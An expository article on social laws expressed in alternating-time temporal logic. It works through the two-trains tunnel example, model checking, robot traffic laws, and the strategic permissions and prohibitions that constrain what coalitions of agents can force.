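# Social laws in alternating-time logic: restricting what agents can bring about

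## Games, strategies and the logic of what agents can force

In computer science research on multi-agent systems, a social law is a rule that forbids certain actions in certain situations so that the system as a whole behaves as its designer intends. An agent is anything that can choose between actions, such as a robot, a program, a train or a person. For example, a traffic rule that requires drivers to keep to the right removes one of their options and makes head-on collisions rare, but drivers can still choose where to go.

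The designer of such a law needs a precise way to state its purpose. That purpose may concern what happens, such as two trains never being in a tunnel together, or what an agent can bring about, such as each train still being able to get through the tunnel. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language that can express both. Its characteristic formula, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, means that the group of agents A can make φ true whatever the other agents do.

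In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman gave alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) its standard form in 2002, five years after a first version. They wanted to verify "open" systems, meaning hardware or software whose behaviour depends partly on an environment it does not control. In *Social Laws in Alternating Time*, from the mid-2000s, van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge used ATL to express the aims of social laws. Najib (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, counts ATL and its extension ATL* among the most widely used formalisms for reasoning about several agents.

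### Two trains and a tunnel

The standard example comes from van der Hoek and colleagues. One train, E, runs eastwards round a circuit and another, W, runs westwards. Each has its own track except in a narrow tunnel, where they share one. At any moment a train is away from the tunnel, waiting to enter it, or in it. At each step it either moves to its next position (from away to waiting, from waiting to in, from in to away) or idles. Both trains start away from the tunnel. If both are in the tunnel at once, they have crashed and can only idle from then on.

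Three positions for each of two trains make nine states, and the trains can reach all nine from the start. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Co-ordination and Co-operation in Agent Systems*, who borrow the example to study how such trains might argue about what to do, list every transition:

| State | E | W | Both idle | Only W moves | Only E moves | Both move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | away | away | q0 | q1 | q3 | q5 |
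| q1 | away | waiting | q1 | q2 | q5 | q6 |
| q2 | away | in | q2 | q0 | q6 | q3 |
| q3 | waiting | away | q3 | q5 | q4 | q7 |
| q4 | in | away | q4 | q7 | q0 | q1 |
| q5 | waiting | waiting | q5 | q6 | q7 | q8 |
| q6 | waiting | in | q6 | q3 | q8 | q4 |
| q7 | in | waiting | q7 | q8 | q1 | q2 |
| q8 | in | in | q8 | – | – | – |

The table is an example of a game model, which has a finite set of states, a list of the basic facts true in each state (here, where each train is), the actions each agent has in each state, and a function that gives the next state for every combination of actions, one per agent. Every agent must have at least one action in every state, so even crashed trains can idle. The agents act simultaneously, and their actions together fully determine the next state. Anything outside the designer's control, such as weather or other traffic, is modelled as another agent. A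 game in which players take turns can be modelled by giving all agents but one a single action in each state.

Alur and colleagues call this object a concurrent game structure. Van der Hoek and colleagues use a close variant, the action-based alternating transition system, which lists for each action the states in which an agent may perform it. This is convenient for laws, since forbidding an action in a state means deleting that state from the action's list.

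### Strategies and outcomes

A coalition is any set of agents considered as acting together. It may be empty, have one member or contain every agent. An agent's strategy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation, and a coalition's joint strategy consists of one strategy for each member.

A joint strategy s for a coalition A fixes only the actions of A's members, so many futures remain possible. The outcomes of s from a state q, written out(q, s), are all the infinite sequences of states that start at q and can occur when the members of A follow s and the other agents choose any actions available to them.

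One strategy for E is to idle in q5 and q6, the two states where E is waiting and W is waiting or in the tunnel, and to move in every other state. If W idles forever, the outcome from q0 is q0, q3, q4, q0, and so on, and E goes round freely. If W drives into the tunnel and stays there, the outcome is q0, q5, q6, q6, q6, and so on, and E is stuck forever. No outcome of this strategy contains the crash state q8, because a crash can only follow from q5, q6 or q7. E idles in the first two, and in q7, where E is in the tunnel and W waits outside, E leaves.

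Alur and colleagues let a strategy depend on the whole history of states so far. The rule for E uses only the current state, so it is a memoryless strategy. The difference doesn't affect which ATL formulas are true, because by a theorem in Bulling, Dix and Jamroga's *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability*, a coalition that can force an ATL goal with memory can also force it without. Both kinds of strategy require that every agent always sees the current state. This assumption matters because for agents with partial information and full memory, the checking problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case (*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, 2026).

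### The formulas

ATL formulas start from the basic facts, such as inE ("E is in the tunnel"), and build up with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). To these the logic adds strategic formulas, in which a coalition in double angle brackets stands directly before a temporal operator:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○φ: A can force φ to be true in the *next* state.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩□φ: A can force φ to be true *always*, from now on.
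- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇φ: A can force φ to be true *eventually*, now or at some later step.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ): A can force ψ to become true at some point, with φ true at every step *until* then.

Each is defined in the same way. For example, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩□φ is true in state q if there is a joint strategy s for A such that φ holds at every position of every sequence in out(q, s). The strategy is chosen first and must work against every response to it. "Eventually φ" is shorthand for "true U φ", so the grammar needs only next, always and until. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby (2008), in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, found that this grammar cannot in general express "A can force φ U ψ to fail" without one further operator, called release.

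Write crash for inE ∧ inW. In the starting state q0 of the trains:

- ⟨⟨E⟩⟩◇inE is true. E can get into the tunnel: it moves twice. Nothing in the formula rules out a crash on arrival.
- ⟨⟨E⟩⟩□¬crash is true. E can see to it that there is never a crash, by the strategy described above. The same holds for W, by symmetry.
- ⟨⟨W⟩⟩(¬inE U inW) is true. W can keep the tunnel free of E until W itself is inside, because by moving twice it arrives no later than E possibly could.
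- ⟨⟨E⟩⟩◇(inE ∧ ¬inW) is false. E cannot force its way to having the tunnel to itself.

Strategic formulas can be nested to describe the power to control what agents can bring about. The formula ⟨⟨W⟩⟩□¬⟨⟨E⟩⟩○(inE ∧ ¬inW) means that W can ensure that E never has the power to be alone in the tunnel at the next step. It is true in q0 because W can drive into the tunnel and stay there, and E has no action along the way that guarantees it will be alone in the tunnel.

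The empty coalition ∅ fixes nobody's actions, so its outcomes are all the paths the model permits, and ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩φ means that φ holds on every path. A strategy for the coalition of all agents fixes every action and leaves exactly one path, so a formula with all agents in the brackets means that φ holds on some path. For the trains, some paths lead to a crash, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□¬crash is false and ⟨⟨E,W⟩⟩◇crash is true.

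Computation tree logic (CTL), an older logic that engineers use to verify hardware and software, has only two path quantifiers, "on every path" and "on some path". ATL has both, as well as quantifiers between them that express what a particular group of agents can force. Alur and colleagues illustrate the difference with the memory system of a multiprocessor computer called Gigamax, where no processor should ever be permanently blocked from a memory cell. Engineers had expressed this in CTL by requiring that there always be some path on which processor *a* eventually reads and some path on which it eventually writes. A system can meet that requirement even if *a* gets access only when all the other processors cooperate. The ATL version uses ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇read and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇write instead, which require that *a* can get access no matter what the others do.

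⟨⟨A⟩⟩ describes what the agents in A are able to bring about and does not predict what they will do. Each train can prevent a crash forever on its own, but crashes are still possible because neither train has to use the strategy that prevents them. A social law can rule out these crashes by forbidding some of the trains' actions.

The other concerns negation. When agents move simultaneously, "A cannot force φ" is a weaker claim than "the others can prevent φ". Suppose both trains are waiting, in q5, and φ says that exactly one train will be in the tunnel at the next step. E cannot force φ, because if E moves, W may move too, and if E idles, W may idle too. But W cannot prevent φ either, because whichever action W picks, E may pick the opposite one. Alur and colleagues give an abstract game in which, likewise, neither player can force a certain statement to be true or force it to be false.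 In games where the players take turns, either A can force φ or the others can prevent it.

### How a computer checks a formula

Checking a formula against a model means finding the states in which it is true. For ATL, this reduces to computing one operation, which Alur and colleagues call Pre. Given a coalition A and a set T of states, Pre(A, T) is the set of states in which A has a joint action that takes the system to a state in T at the next step, whatever the other agents choose. Applying Pre once is enough for "next" formulas, and the other temporal formulas are checked by applying it repeatedly.

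To find the states where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇φ holds, the algorithm starts with the states where φ is true and repeatedly adds every state from which A can force the next state into the set, until a round adds nothing. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ), it starts with the states where ψ is true and proceeds the same way, but adds only states where φ is true. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩□φ, it starts with the states where φ is true and repeatedly removes every state from which A cannot keep the next state in the set, until a round removes nothing. Each loop must stop because the number of states is finite. When one strategic formula is nested inside another, the algorithm evaluates the inner one first and then treats the result as an atomic proposition.

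The procedure is correct because "eventually" and "always" unfold one step at a time. As Bulling and colleagues write the equivalence for "always",

⟨⟨A⟩⟩□φ ↔ φ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○⟨⟨A⟩⟩□φ.

The agents in A can keep φ true for ever exactly when φ is true now and they can force the next state to be one from which they can keep φ true for ever.

Here is the run for ⟨⟨E⟩⟩◇(inE ∧ ¬inW), the formula about E having the tunnel to itself.

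*Start.* E is in the tunnel and W is not in q4 and q7. The set is {q4, q7}.

In round 1, q3 joins the set. E is waiting there and W is away, so E can move, which leads to q4 if W idles and q7 if W moves, and both are already in the set. State q5 stays out because moving leads to the crash state q8 if W also moves, and idling leads to q5 or q6. State q6, where W is in the tunnel, stays out because moving leads to q8 unless W leaves at that moment, and idling leads to q6 or q3. States q0, q1 and q2 stay out because E is away, two steps from the tunnel, and q8 stays out because no transition leads from it to another state. The set is now {q3, q4, q7}.

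In round 2, the new member q3 might allow other states to join the set. If E moves from q0, the next state is q3 if W idles but q5 if W moves. If E moves from q2 or idles from q6, the next state is q3 only if W leaves the tunnel at that step. No state joins, so the computation stops.

The formula is true in q3, q4 and q7 and false elsewhere, including the starting state. With both trains in the brackets, a state joins the set if at least one joint action leads into it. Round 1 then adds q3, q5 and q6, and round 2 adds q0, q1 and q2, leaving only the crash state outside. The trains can therefore bring about the outcome together from the starting state, although E cannot do so alone.

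The shrinking computation for ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□¬crash starts with q0 to q7. With nobody's actions fixed, a state survives only if all its successors are in the set. The first round removes q5, q6 and q7, because each has q8 as a possible successor. Each of q0 to q4 has a possible successor among those three, so the second round empties the set, and safety is not guaranteed in any state. For ⟨⟨E⟩⟩□¬crash, the computation starts from the same eight states and removes none. Recording, for each surviving state, an action that keeps the system in the set gives the earlier strategy, which is to idle in q5 and q6, move in q7, and do anything in the rest.

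### ATL* and the cost of checking

In ATL, every temporal operator needs its own coalition directly in front of it. ATL* drops this restriction, so a single strategy can be required to achieve a compound goal, such as making φ and ψ each true infinitely often (□◇φ ∧ □◇ψ). Agents may need memory to achieve such goals. In an example from Najib, two warehouse robots must keep serving two loading bays, and they complete a delivery only if both choose the same bay and the aisle, which an environment agent controls, is clear. Without memory, the robots make the same choice every time they return to the starting point, so the environment can keep one of the bays from being served. A controller that remembers which bay the robots served last solves the problem.

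The added expressive power has a price, which computer scientists state in terms of complexity classes. Four of them recur in the work on social laws:

- **P**: an algorithm solves the problem in a number of steps that is at most a polynomial in the size *n* of the input.
- **NP-complete**: an algorithm can verify a proposed solution in polynomial time, but the problem is as hard as any with that property, and nobody knows a polynomial algorithm that finds solutions.
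- **EXPTIME**: the number of steps may grow as 2 to the power of a polynomial in *n*.
- **2EXPTIME**: the exponent may itself grow exponentially, as in 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which passes four billion at *n* = 5.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it.

Checking an ATL formula against a given model is in P, and Alur and colleagues prove that the time needed is proportional to the number of transitions in the model multiplied by the length of the formula. The train model has only 33 transitions, so checking a formula against it is fast. Checking an ATL* formula is 2EXPTIME-complete in general, but takes polynomial time if the length of the formula is bounded. Deciding whether an ATL formula is true in at least one model, rather than in a given one, is EXPTIME-complete.

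Checking ATL formulas is efficient relative to the size of a model written out in full, like the table of the trains, but such tables grow fast. Ten trains with three positions each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states. With two actions per train, a state can have 1,024 joint actions, so the table can have up to about 60 million rows. In practice, engineers describe a system compactly, component by component. Relative to the size of a compact description with a variable number of agents, Laroussinie and colleagues place ATL checking in classes above NP, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

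Software for the task is therefore designed to handle large sets of states as logical expressions, without listing each state. Alur and colleagues cite such a checker for ATL in a tool called MOCHA, which van der Hoek and colleagues used for their social laws. For the harder logic, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL*AS*, built a checker on the same principle and tested it on synthetic benchmarks and a cybersecurity scenario. It clearly outperformed a version that lists states one by one, and it ran faster still when they checked only finite stretches of behaviour.

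## A social law: an objective and a list of forbidden actions

The idea of giving programs something like traffic rules predates its formulation in ATL. Moses and Tennenholtz proposed it in a 1990 technical report, and Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, developed it for mobile robots. A project at Stanford planned to fill a building with about a hundred robots, which members of the department would program separately. No single programmer could foresee every way the robots might get in each other's way. The robots could resolve conflicts as they arose by negotiating or appealing to a central controller, but with so many robots they might have to do so at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a rule fixed in advance, such as keeping to the right of every path. Each programmer gives up the plans that the rule forbids, but can rely on every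 other robot to follow the same rule.

### Robots on a grid

The test case is a grid of n rows and n columns, like the aisles of a warehouse. At each step, a robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring point, and two robots collide if they occupy the same point. From time to time, a robot receives a new destination.

One traffic law makes every robot follow the same snake-like circuit through all the points of the grid, without ever stopping. The robots never collide and don't need sensors. But the law leaves the programmer nothing to decide, and a robot may have to travel round almost the whole grid to reach a point next to it. On a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, that is nearly a million steps.

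A more elaborate law is designed for robots that can see the points next to them. One-way streets form a coarser grid over the original one. The first robot to reach a junction goes first, and if two arrive together, the one travelling along a column does. A fixed procedure governs movement inside the blocks between the streets. If there are at most about the square root of n robots, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes at most t + 2n steps, plus a term that becomes negligible compared with n as the grid grows. A trip of n steps therefore takes up to about three times as long as it would on an empty grid. The robots still choose their destinations and the order in which they visit them.

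Shoham and Tennenholtz define a constraint as a pair (a, φ), which forbids action a in every state where the condition φ is true. They define a social law as a set of these pairs with at most one for each action. The possible outcomes of an action depend on the law in force. For example, a left turn at a crossroads can end in a new street or in a collision if other drivers may do anything, but only in the new street if they obey the traffic rules.

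The designer marks some states as *focal states*, between which an agent may need to travel. A law is *useful* if, for any two focal states, each agent has a plan that obeys the law and is certain to take it from one to the other, whatever the other agents do within the law. Each added prohibition helps an agent plan by making the others more predictable, but it also leaves the agent fewer actions to plan with.

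Usefulness is a claim about what an agent can force, so ATL can state it in one formula. Write at(i, f) for "agent i is in its focal state f". The requirement is

⋀ (at(i, f) → ⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇at(i, g)),

where the large ∧ joins one such implication for every agent i and every pair of different focal states f and g. Two robots with three focal states each give twelve implications, and the law has to make all of them true in every state that the robots can reach. The match with the 1995 definition is close but not exact. There, a plan consults only the agent's own state, while an ATL strategy may depend on the state of the whole system, so the formula is somewhat easier to satisfy.

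Shoham and Tennenholtz also assume that all agents have the same actions and are subject to the same law, which they describe as a convenience. They further assume that every agent obeys the law, and they expect this assumption to be harder to drop.

### Deleting actions from a game model

Van der Hoek and colleagues keep the prohibitions but let the designer choose what the law should achieve. They define a social law as a pair (φ, β). The *objective* φ is any ATL formula, and the *constraint* β assigns to each action the set of states in which the law forbids it. Each action belongs to one agent, so β can treat agents differently.

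A constraint must be *reasonable*, meaning it leaves every agent at least one action in every state. Without this condition, a constraint could forbid every action. This would stop the system, and the result would no longer be a game model.

The designer implements β in a game model S by removing the states where β forbids an action from that action's list of available states. This removes every combination of actions that contains a forbidden one. The remaining combinations lead to the same states as before, and the states and the facts true in them do not change. The new model is written S † β.

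The law is *effective* if ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□φ is true in the initial state of S † β, that is, if φ holds in every state the agents can reach through permitted actions. States where φ is false may stay in the model as long as no permitted path leads to them.

When φ contains strategic formulas, their truth also depends on the constrained model. In ⟨⟨E⟩⟩◇inE, for example, both E and the other agents can use only permitted actions. A law can therefore give one agent a power by forbidding some of another agent's actions.

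### Laws for the two trains

The trains of the previous section show how much depends on the objective. Van der Hoek and colleagues start with

O1 = ¬(inE ∧ inW),

which rules out a crash. They consider three constraints:

| Constraint | Forbidden to E | Forbidden to W |
|---|---|---|
| β1 | moving in q5 and q6 | moving in q7 |
| β2 | moving in every state | moving in every state |
| β3 | moving in q5 and q6; idling in q4 and q7 | moving in q7; idling in q2 and q6 |

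Under β1, E waits outside the tunnel when W is also waiting (q5) or already inside (q6), and W waits outside when E is inside (q7). β1 deletes the three transitions that lead into the crash state from q5, q6 and q7, so it is effective for O1. It also deletes three harmless transitions, such as the one from q5 to q7, in which E enters while W waits. This leaves 27 of the original 33 transitions.

β2 makes both trains idle at their starting points for ever. It is reasonable, because idling is an action, and it is just as effective for O1 as β1 is. The fault lies in the objective. Deleting actions never creates a new path, so once a law has made the crash unreachable, any further prohibition keeps it unreachable. An objective that only rules out bad states sets no limit on how much a law may take away.

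The authors therefore strengthen the objective so that each train can still get round the circuit. Their formula is easiest to follow in two steps, here called O2 and O3. O2 consists of O1 and, for each train i,

- away_i → ⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇waiting_i
- waiting_i → ⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇in_i

O3 adds, for each train i,

- in_i → ⟨⟨i⟩⟩○away_i

The original has "in_i ∧ O1" where O2 has "in_i", but this doesn't change which laws are effective, since O1 must hold in every reachable state. Together the clauses amount to Shoham and Tennenholtz's requirement, with a train's three positions as its focal states and one step as the deadline for leaving the tunnel.

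O2 rules out β2, because a train that is never allowed to move cannot reach the waiting position. It also rules out β1, because in q6 W may stay in the tunnel indefinitely, so E has no strategy for entering. Atkinson and Bench-Capon notice that a train can remain in the tunnel for ever without breaking this law, but they assume that trains leave at the first opportunity, which ATL does not. If the clause were ⟨⟨E,W⟩⟩◇inE, β1 would satisfy it, since the two trains can together get E into the tunnel.

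The clause that O3 adds rules out laws that hold a train inside the tunnel. Suppose a law makes E stay in the tunnel until W arrives outside, and then makes E leave. Such a law can satisfy O2, because W can always get in by first going to the entrance. But if W never comes, E never gets out, so O3 fails.

β3 is van der Hoek and colleagues' answer to O3. It keeps the prohibitions of β1 and also forbids idling in the tunnel, which obliges a train inside to leave at the next step. They state that β3 is effective for O3, but the transition table contradicts this. In q5, where both trains are waiting, β3 forbids E to move but does not forbid W to idle. If both idle, the system stays in q5. W can repeat this for ever, and E, whose only permitted action is to idle, never gets into the tunnel. The clause waitingE → ⟨⟨E⟩⟩◇inE is therefore false in q5, and the trains reach q5 in one step from the start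 if both move.

The repair is to forbid W to idle in q5 as well. Each train then has exactly one action there, so the constraint is still reasonable. The trains keep all four combinations of actions in q0, q1 and q3. From the other reachable states the transitions are:

- from q2 to q0 or q3
- from q4 to q0 or q1
- from q5 to q6
- from q6 to q3
- from q7 to q1

None of these leads to q8. A train that is away reaches the waiting position in one move, and a train in the tunnel leaves at the next step. If W is waiting, it can enter at once from q1 and q5, and after a one-step delay from q7. E can enter at once from q3. Its longest wait is from q5, where the system passes through q6 and q3 before E enters at the third step. Every clause of O3 holds, so the repaired constraint is effective.

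The law also makes ⟨⟨E⟩⟩◇(inE ∧ ¬inW) true in the starting state, where it was false without a law. Because W may no longer block the way, E can now get through on its own, although it can no longer enter whenever it likes.

The trains' law also has a version in plain words, which Bench-Capon, in *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms*, compares to the exceptions familiar from legislation. Every train must move, except that the eastbound train, when waiting, must idle unless the westbound train is away. This wording closes the gap in q5, because the westbound train must always move. But it restricts the trains more than the repair requires, leaving each with exactly one permitted action in every state, as with the snake-like circuit on the grid. From the start, the system therefore runs through q0, q5, q6, q3, q7 and q2, and then repeats q3, q7 and q2 forever. O3 holds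 along this path.

Bench-Capon also points out that the subjects of a law must be able to tell whether they are complying with it. E is allowed to enter only when W is away, but if W's part of the circuit is long and out of sight, E might not know whether W is away. The suggested remedy is a signal that shows trains when they must not move. In game models, agents are assumed to have this kind of knowledge.

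Objectives can also include permissions. Van der Hoek and colleagues introduce a basic fact for each action, which is true where the action is legal. If an objective requires that the trains never crash and that moving is always legal for both, no constraint is effective, because two moves by both trains lead from q0 through q5 to q8. If moving must always be legal only for E, a designer can satisfy the objective by keeping W at its starting point. Permission to move therefore differs from the powers in O3, which depend on what the other train may do.

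### What a prohibition can single out

State q5 is also useful for comparing different kinds of prohibition, because only one of the four combinations of actions there, both trains moving, leads to the crash.

A constraint in van der Hoek and colleagues' sense cannot forbid that combination alone. It has to forbid either E or W from moving, and either choice also rules out one of the safe entries. Bench-Capon explains that laws so often forbid actions when their purpose is to prevent a state because agents do not know which combination of actions they are taking part in. A law therefore has to forbid any action that might contribute to the bad outcome. For example, "Keep off the grass" applies to everyone, although no single walk across the lawn does noticeable damage.

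Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues take another approach in *On the Logic of Normative Systems*, where a normative system is a set of forbidden transitions between states. Every state must keep at least one permitted outgoing transition. The logic replaces CTL's "on every path" and "on some path" with operators for what is obligatory and what is permissible under a given normative system. A designer can delete the transition from q5 to q8 and leave the other three in place. But this rule does not determine which train has to hold back, and the formulas cannot express what either train can still force, because they do not mention coalitions.

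Wu, Wang and Xie (2011), in *A Framework for Coalitional Normative Systems*, apply the prohibition to joint actions, which are combinations of actions by the members of a coalition. In their example, two agents have two actions each, and the four combinations lead to four different states. No constraint on individual actions can delete just one of the four, because forbidding either of its two component actions also deletes another combination. However, the designer can always rewrite a constraint on individual actions as a list of forbidden joint actions of all the agents.

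For the trains in q5, forbidding the joint action "both move" has the same effect as forbidding the transition to the crash. The two kinds of rule differ in effect when several joint actions lead to the same state. If the model recorded only how many trains are in the tunnel, E entering alone and W entering alone would produce the same transition. Forbidding that transition would exclude both, but a rule on joint actions could exclude only one.

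Such a precise deletion leaves a system that is in general no longer an ordinary game model, because what one agent may do depends on what another is doing at the same moment. Wu and colleagues assume that the members of the coalition negotiate before they act, so they adapt the meaning of ATL formulas. An agent may choose an action if at least one permitted joint action contains it, and only permitted joint actions count as possible responses.

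Under this definition, E can ensure from q5 that it enters the tunnel alone, because the only permitted joint action in which E moves is the one where W idles. By the same reasoning, W can ensure that it enters alone. In an ordinary game model, two agents can never have the power to force incompatible outcomes, since both could use their strategies at once. Here the trains have that power because the law forbids them from moving at the same time. Each train's power depends on the other giving way in the negotiation, and the model does not determine which one will.

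*Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) returns to Shoham and Tennenholtz's form, an action paired with a condition, but allows any ATL formula as the condition. Its language is called SLAM, for social laws on ATL-style models. A basic law assigns formulas to some of the agents' actions, and an agent may perform such an action only in states where the action's formula is true. Actions without a formula stay permitted. [N]φ means that φ is true once law N is in force, so a SLAM formula can express that a law is effective.

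Such conditions still forbid individual actions, so they cannot single out "both move" either. They let the designer give the reason for a prohibition in place of a list of states. For example, let law N1 permit E to move except where

waitingE ∧ ⟨⟨W⟩⟩○inW

is true, that is, where E is waiting and W can make sure of being in the tunnel at the next step. Among the states where E is waiting, W has this power in q5, by moving, and in q6, by idling, but not in q3. N1 therefore forbids E to move in q5 and q6, exactly as β1 does. Let N2 be the same law with the trains exchanged. On its own it forbids W to move in q5 and q7.

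Galimullin and Kuijer define several ways to combine laws. The product N1 × N2 permits only the actions that both laws permit. In q5 it forbids both trains from moving, so they wait for each other forever. The sum N1 + N2 permits any action that either law permits. Here that removes every restriction, because N1 does not restrict W and N2 does not restrict E.

The composition N1 ∘ N2 applies N1 first and then evaluates the conditions of N2 in the resulting model. In q5, E may no longer move, so it cannot ensure that it will be in the tunnel at the next step, and N2 does not stop W. In q7, E is already inside and can stay there, so N2 still forbids W to enter. The result is β1. Composing the laws in the opposite order gives its mirror image, in which W gives way. Two rules that treat the trains alike can therefore produce either a standstill or a working system, depending on how the designer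 combines them.

In the train example, a designer could also write any list of states as a condition, because different facts are true in each state. In general, though, a list can treat two states differently even if they satisfy the same formulas, which a SLAM condition cannot do. Deciding whether a suitable law exists is NP-complete in SLAM, as it was for Shoham and Tennenholtz's simpler conditions.

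SLAM also handles reasonableness differently. Van der Hoek and colleagues do not count a list as a constraint if it leaves an agent with no action. In SLAM, a basic law that forbids an agent every action in some state does not apply to that agent there, and the agent may do anything that was available before. The product follows the same principle when two laws have no permitted action in common. Suppose a designer forms the product of N1 and a rule that E must never idle. In q5, N1 permits E only to idle and the other rule permits it only to move, so E gets both actions back and a crash is possible again. If the designer instead composes the laws, with N1 first, idling is already E's only remaining action, so the rule against idling does not apply and E idles.

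## What it means that a group can no longer force an outcome

Some of the objectives for the trains rule out an event, such as a crash. Others give an agent a power, such as being able to enter the tunnel. A designer may also want to take a power away, so that a group can no longer force some outcome. In *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues (2022) call an objective that gives a power a *strategic permission* and one that takes a power away a *strategic prohibition*. A permission has the basic form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ and requires coalition A to be able to force φ. A prohibition has the basic form ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ and requires A to be unable to force φ. In both, φ is purely temporal, meaning it describes a course of events and contains no coalition. A designer can join several permissions, or several prohibitions, with "and" and "or".

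### Road races and ambulances

In the example of a prohibition, a set D of juvenile delinquents should not be able to organise a road race, written ¬⟨⟨D⟩⟩◇race. A law that forbids everyone to drive fast would achieve this. But the town may also want every ambulance to be able to drive at 20 miles per hour or more. This is a strategic permission, and a general ban on such speeds would violate it. A law that forbids only the members of D to drive fast meets both objectives. More generally, a new law can undo what an earlier one achieved. Alechina and colleagues suggest that the designer prevent this by joining the old objectives to the new one with "and".

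Their main example of a permission is that each ambulance i should be able to park in its own place at the hospital:

⟨⟨i⟩⟩□(ready_i → ○parked_i).

The ambulance must have a strategy that guarantees that, whenever it is ready to park, it is parked at the next step. The law achieves this by forbidding everyone else to park in that place.

If an ambulance can avoid ever being ready to park, it has a strategy that makes the formula true without any law, because the "if" part never applies. The objective ready_i → ⟨⟨i⟩⟩○parked_i avoids this problem if it must hold in every reachable state, as van der Hoek and colleagues require of an effective law. Alechina and colleagues evaluate an objective only at the start, so they would have to put "on every path, always" in front of it.

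A prohibition can also hold in the starting state and fail later. Without a law, train E can ensure from state q3 that it eventually has the tunnel to itself, but it can't do so from the starting state q0. The prohibition ¬⟨⟨E⟩⟩◇(inE ∧ ¬inW) therefore holds at the start but fails one step later if only E moves. A designer who wants E never to have this power must require the prohibition to hold in every reachable state.

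### A game with an alarm

Readers can easily overestimate what a strategic prohibition rules out. Suppose two agents, X and Y, each pick 0 or 1 at every step without seeing the other's pick. If the picks match, an alarm sounds at the next step. Otherwise, the alarm stays silent.

| | Y picks 0 | Y picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **X picks 0** | alarm | silence |
| **X picks 1** | silence | alarm |

Whatever X picks, Y may pick the other number, so X cannot force the alarm. Y may also pick the same number, so X cannot prevent it. The same is true of Y. Four claims about X and the alarm, which sound alike in ordinary speech, come apart here:

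| Claim | Formula | Without a law |
|---|---|---|
| X cannot force the alarm | ¬⟨⟨X⟩⟩○alarm | true |
| Y can prevent the alarm | ⟨⟨Y⟩⟩○¬alarm | false |
| The alarm will not sound | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩○¬alarm | false |
| X does not want the alarm | none | the model leaves this open |

Even without a social law, neither X nor Y can force the alarm to sound on their own, so the strategic prohibition already holds for each of them. But if both choose at random, the alarm sounds half the time.

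The claims in the first three rows grow stronger from top to bottom. If the alarm will not sound whatever anyone does, then Y can prevent it with any strategy. If Y can prevent it, then X cannot force it, since otherwise both could carry out their strategies at once and the alarm would both sound and not sound. Neither inference works in reverse. For example, X may be unable to force the alarm even though Y cannot prevent it, because, as with the two trains waiting in q5, Y has a response that would spoil each of X's choices but doesn't know which one to use.

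The prohibition is weaker still over a longer period. X cannot force the alarm to sound *eventually* either, because for every strategy of X, some sequence of picks by Y avoids every match. But if X chooses by tossing a coin at each step, and Y cannot foresee the toss, the chance of a match is one half each time, however Y picks. The chance of ten silent steps in a row is then 1 in 1,024, and the chance of permanent silence is zero. ATL does not count this as a power, because its strategies prescribe a definite action in each situation and must achieve the goal on every possible path, however improbable. So ¬⟨⟨X⟩⟩◇alarm can hold even though X, acting alone, can make it practically certain that the alarm will sound.

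The road race example has the same weakness. Even without a law, ¬⟨⟨D⟩⟩◇race is true if other drivers could, by luck, always get in the way, even if in practice they never do. A town that wants no races needs the stronger objective ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□¬race. Banning everyone from driving fast would achieve both objectives, assuming a race requires speed.

A prohibition gives more protection when the other agents can also prevent the outcome. For example, suppose two officers, X and Y, each hold the key to one of a safe's two locks. Neither can open the safe alone, and each can keep it shut by refusing to turn the key. A designer can state both that X cannot force the safe open, ¬⟨⟨X⟩⟩◇open, and that Y can keep it shut, ⟨⟨Y⟩⟩□¬open. Y's ability to keep it shut protects the contents if Y is reliable.

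The officers can still open the safe together, just as X and Y can set off the alarm by agreeing on a number. A prohibition on a coalition also covers every smaller coalition inside it, since members who cannot force an outcome together cannot force it in a smaller group. It does not cover larger coalitions. Even if D cannot force a race, D and one more driver might be able to, so the coalition named in the formula determines how much collusion the designer has taken into account.

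The game model doesn't represent what X wants, and X's ability to force the alarm doesn't depend on whether X wants it. Alechina and colleagues deliberately leave out goals and preferences, because different organisations may have built the agents and the designer often doesn't know what they want. They contrast this with work by Bulling and Dastani in 2016, where the designer knows how much each agent values various outcomes and looks for a norm that achieves the objective in an equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone. A law based on abilities doesn't require the designer to know the agents' preferences, but the designer can't use it to predict which powers the agents will use.

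### Who gains and who loses power

Now suppose that a law forbids X to pick 1. X must then pick 0, so Y can set off the alarm by picking 0 or prevent it by picking 1. By restricting X, the law has given Y complete control of the alarm. The prohibition ¬⟨⟨Y⟩⟩○alarm, which held without the law, is now false.

A general rule governs such shifts. Let R be the set of agents that the law restricts, and let φ be purely temporal.

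- If A contains every agent in R, the law can take from A the power to force φ, but cannot give A that power.
- If A contains no agent in R, the law can give A the power to force φ, but cannot take it away.
- If A contains some agents in R but not all, the law can do either.

Wu and colleagues prove the statements for coalitions that contain all or none of R. The proof covers their more general laws, which may forbid joint actions and include ordinary constraints as a special case.

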